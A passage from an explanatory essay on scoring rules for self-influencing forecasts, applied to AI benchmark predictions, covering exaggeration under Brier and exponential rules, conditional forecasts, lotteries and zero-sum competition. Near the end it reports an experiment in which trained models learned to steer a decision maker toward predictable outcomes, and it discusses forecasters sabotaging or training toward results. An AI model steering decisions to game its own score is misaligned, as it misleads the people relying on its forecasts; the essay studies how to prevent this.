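Score if it does not: e^(Kp) × (1/K − p)

This rule is proper if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. In the coding example, an influential forecaster exaggerates by 0.3/K, so a larger K makes the forecaster more honest. The table compares the rules.

| Scoring rule | Best report | True chance | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 87.5% | 76.3% | 11.3 points |
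| Logarithmic | 81.0% | 74.3% | 6.7 points |
| Exponential, K = 6 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 5.0 points |
| Brier with a fine equal to the worst Brier loss | 76.0% | 72.8% | 3.2 points |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 72.9% | 71.9% | 1.0 point |

A large K makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 30, a misreport that costs the forecaster one cent when the true chance is 25% costs about $33,000 when the true chance is 75%, roughly 3.3 million times as much for an error of the same size. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this problem. With K = 6, the stakes differ only by a factor of about 20, which an organiser could probably afford, and the exaggeration is still less than half as large as under the Brier score.

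An honest forecaster may also have more than one accurate forecast to choose from. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each prove accurate if published. The exponential rule above gives the highest score to the highest accurate forecast, so the forecaster would do best by announcing 90% and helping to cause the run. Reversing the rule would favour 10%, but the organiser would have to know beforehand which outcome was better.

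The organiser would need an estimate of L to use these rules on a benchmark forecast, but nobody seems to have measured how much published forecasts change benchmark results.

### More than two possible results

Most benchmark forecasts give probabilities for a range of scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every forecaster with a given amount of influence. When influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to it.

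The impossibility result still applies to the total score if the organiser asks separate yes-or-no questions about whether the benchmark result will exceed 70% and whether it will exceed 80%. The two thresholds create three possible outcomes, and the sum of proper scores for the two questions is a proper score for all three. The organiser could score a single threshold instead, but would learn much less.

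The errors can be large enough to matter. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random cases with five outcomes and calculated the forecast that would score best in each under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The average distance between these forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The cases were simple and invented, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in real forecasts.

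Another approach changes how the forecaster chooses a report. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly reports the current chance, each time assuming that the report won't change it. Starting from 50% in the coding example, the reports would be 65%, 69.5%, 70.9% and so on, approaching the fixed point of 71.4%. Developers could train AI forecasters to behave this way, but human forecasters who understood their influence would have no reason to.

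Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in a market with many small traders also end up close to a fixed point, because no trader can move the price enough to profit from steering the outcome. A public market on a benchmark score therefore has some protection that a single developer's forecast lacks, but not against a trader who works on the model and can change its score directly.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

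No single probability could be accurate for the hacking test because it had to cover both of the developer's possible decisions. The forecaster can solve this by giving two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of passing if the developer doesn't restrict the model and a 0% chance if it does. Both are accurate whatever the developer decides.

Boeken and colleagues prove that accurate conditional forecasts exist if the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. This means that the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing whether the condition holds, and that no hidden factor affects both the condition and the outcome. Benchmark forecasts can easily break these requirements. If the condition is a pause in development, the forecast might also affect the score by attracting new engineers, so the condition would have to specify staffing as well. If developers tend to pause their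 strongest models, a model's strength affects both the pause and the score, so the condition should also include the early test results that led to the pause.

The usual scoring rules may not reward an accurate conditional forecast, even when one exists. In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets, a developer will use whichever of two training recipes is forecast to be more likely to pass a benchmark threshold. Recipe A has a 50% chance of passing and Recipe B has a 25% chance.

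An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier loss of 0.25, because the developer chooses A and its result is a coin flip. A forecaster who is honest about B but claims that A has only a 20% chance gets an expected loss of 0.19, because the developer then chooses B, whose result is easier to predict. Nobody tests the false claim about A. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee accurate forecasts in these settings, even if the condition separates the forecast from the outcome.

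One solution is to reward the forecaster for the result of the decision, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. If the forecaster gets one point when the model passes, recommending A gives the higher expected score. But the forecaster could still claim that A had a 90% chance, since only the ranking of the recipes matters. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects 0.65 points and one who steers the developer to B expects 0.41. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the two recipes' chances, or steering could again raise the forecaster's expected score.

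A developer could pay an outside adviser this way fairly easily, because it only has to agree on a value for passing the threshold. It would be a poor way to pay the team that trains the model, which could earn more by training towards the benchmark.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to remove the reward for choosing predictable events. The organiser scores only the inaccuracy, (p − R)², which is lowest at a fixed point. Since nobody knows R, the organiser estimates the inaccuracy from n repeated outcomes under the same condition, using

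(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where r is the share of outcomes in which the event happened. This needs at least two outcomes, but it is correct on average even with only two.

Getting the repeated outcomes is the difficult part. Testing the same finished model twice shows how noisy the test is, but the developer was mainly unsure how good the model would be, which doesn't change between tests. Training several copies of the model is better, and Marin did this for its mid-sized Delphi runs but not for the largest one. However, any error in the scaling law affects all the copies, so they aren't independent tests of it. Boeken and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data.

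### Choosing by lottery

In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each option, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose. The market has the same weakness as the forecaster with two recipes, because bets on rejected options never settle. In 2011 Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision maker choose partly at random, giving every option some chance, and divide each score for the chosen option by the probability it had of being chosen.

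Suppose the developer uses the favoured recipe 95% of the time and the other recipe 5% of the time. Dividing each loss by the probability of using that recipe cancels the probability's effect, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses for A and B. An honest forecaster expects 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever recipe is favoured. Claiming that A has a 20% chance raises the expected loss on A to 0.34 and the total to 0.53. Steering the developer's choice no longer helps the forecaster, because the losses for both recipes count equally.

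Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. A developer could use a lottery to choose between small training runs, where the worse recipe might waste only a few hundred dollars. It is very unlikely to use one for its largest run, and releasing a dangerous model 5% of the time to keep a forecaster honest would be reckless. Rare options also produce large scores, because the organiser has to multiply the score by 20 for an option chosen 5% of the time.

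It is easier to randomise publication. The forecaster states the chance that the event will happen if the forecast stays secret. A lottery then picks one forecast in five to seal, and the organiser scores only the sealed ones. Publication can't influence those results, so the Brier score again rewards an honest forecast. The drawback is that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In the coding example, if the chance without publication were 60%, publishing that figure would raise the chance to 68%.

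None of the benchmark forecasts described in earlier sections used either kind of lottery. Sealing a random sample seems the most practical option, since it takes very little extra work and any forecaster with many questions could do it.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method avoids lotteries. Two or more forecasters predict the result of each option, and each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses. For each option, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast.

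Suppose two forecasters both claim that Recipe A has a 20% chance, and both are honest about B. The developer chooses B, and each forecaster gets a net score of zero. Either could do better by reporting A's true chance, 50%. The developer would then believe that forecast and choose A, and the honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.09 lower than the liar's. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the developer towards a more predictable recipe, because that helps both forecasters equally.

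Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts that no forecaster can gain by changing alone) the decision maker takes the best option and all the forecasts for it are honest. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other options, but they don't always lose by it either. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee.

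The same idea works in the coding example, which has no decision and so falls outside Hudson's theorems. Suppose two forecasters publish p₁ and p₂, and the true chance is 0.5 plus 0.3 times their average. Under zero-sum Brier scoring, the first forecaster's expected loss relative to the second is

0.7(p₁² − p₂²) − (p₁ − p₂)

This is lowest at p₁ = 1/1.4, or about 0.714, whatever the rival forecasts. Both forecasters therefore choose the fixed point, and neither exaggerates. The case is unusually simple, but it suggests that competition could help with ordinary forecasts as well as conditional ones.

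Hudson's theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. A developer nearly always knows more about its model than outsiders do, and Hudson leaves unequal information for future work. There is some experimental support from a small simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision maker. Zero-sum training prevented this and also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

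For a benchmark forecast, the organiser would have to give at least two teams the same small-run results and pay them according to the difference in their scores. These differences add up to zero across the teams, so the organiser only needs to fund a fixed fee for each team that takes part. Nobody appears to have tried this, even with Marin's public data.

### Forecasters who can act on the result

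All the guarantees above apply to forecasters who influence the outcome through what they publish. Conditional forecasts also account for other people's decisions, as long as the condition covers them. A developer has a separate kind of influence because it can retrain its model after making a forecast, even if the forecast is sealed.

Zero-sum competition still rewards forecasters for using their influence to make their own forecasts come true. Suppose a developer forecasts a 90% chance of passing a threshold and its rival forecasts 70%. If the true chance is 70%, the developer's expected Brier loss is 0.04 higher than the rival's. If the developer raises the chance to 90% with extra training, its expected loss is 0.04 lower than the rival's.

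*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal market on whether a product will be released successfully. An employee who has bet against success has a reason to sabotage the product. The paper describes all the proper scoring rules that never reward actions against the organiser's interests.

The Brier score can be adjusted so that forecasters don't gain from sabotage. An employee who gave the product a 10% chance of success has a loss of 0.81 if it succeeds and 0.01 if it fails, and so gains 0.80 by sabotaging it. If the company also pays every forecaster a bonus of 1 when the product succeeds, nobody can gain from sabotage, whatever they forecast. Everyone has to be offered the bonus because any of them might be the saboteur. Shi and colleagues prove that the cost of this protection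 can grow in proportion to the number of forecasters.

The bonus works because the company knows which outcome it wants. Someone using a benchmark forecast to test a scaling law doesn't want the developer to push the score in either direction, and no strictly proper rule can prevent both. Under such a rule, the higher the developer's forecast probability of success, the more it must be paid for a success relative to a failure. The two payments can therefore be equal for at most one forecast, and at every other forecast the developer gains by pushing the result up or down. A flat fee would remove the incentive to influence the result, but it would also remove the reward for accuracy.

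Even if a scoring rule made a developer perfectly honest, the developer's forecasts might not be evidence about scaling. If a company can train towards a benchmark until its model passes, it can truthfully publish a 100% chance of success. That forecast is a fixed point and would get the best possible score under every proper scoring rule. But unless the developer fixed its training recipe in advance, the forecast is no evidence that the benchmark result follows from scale.
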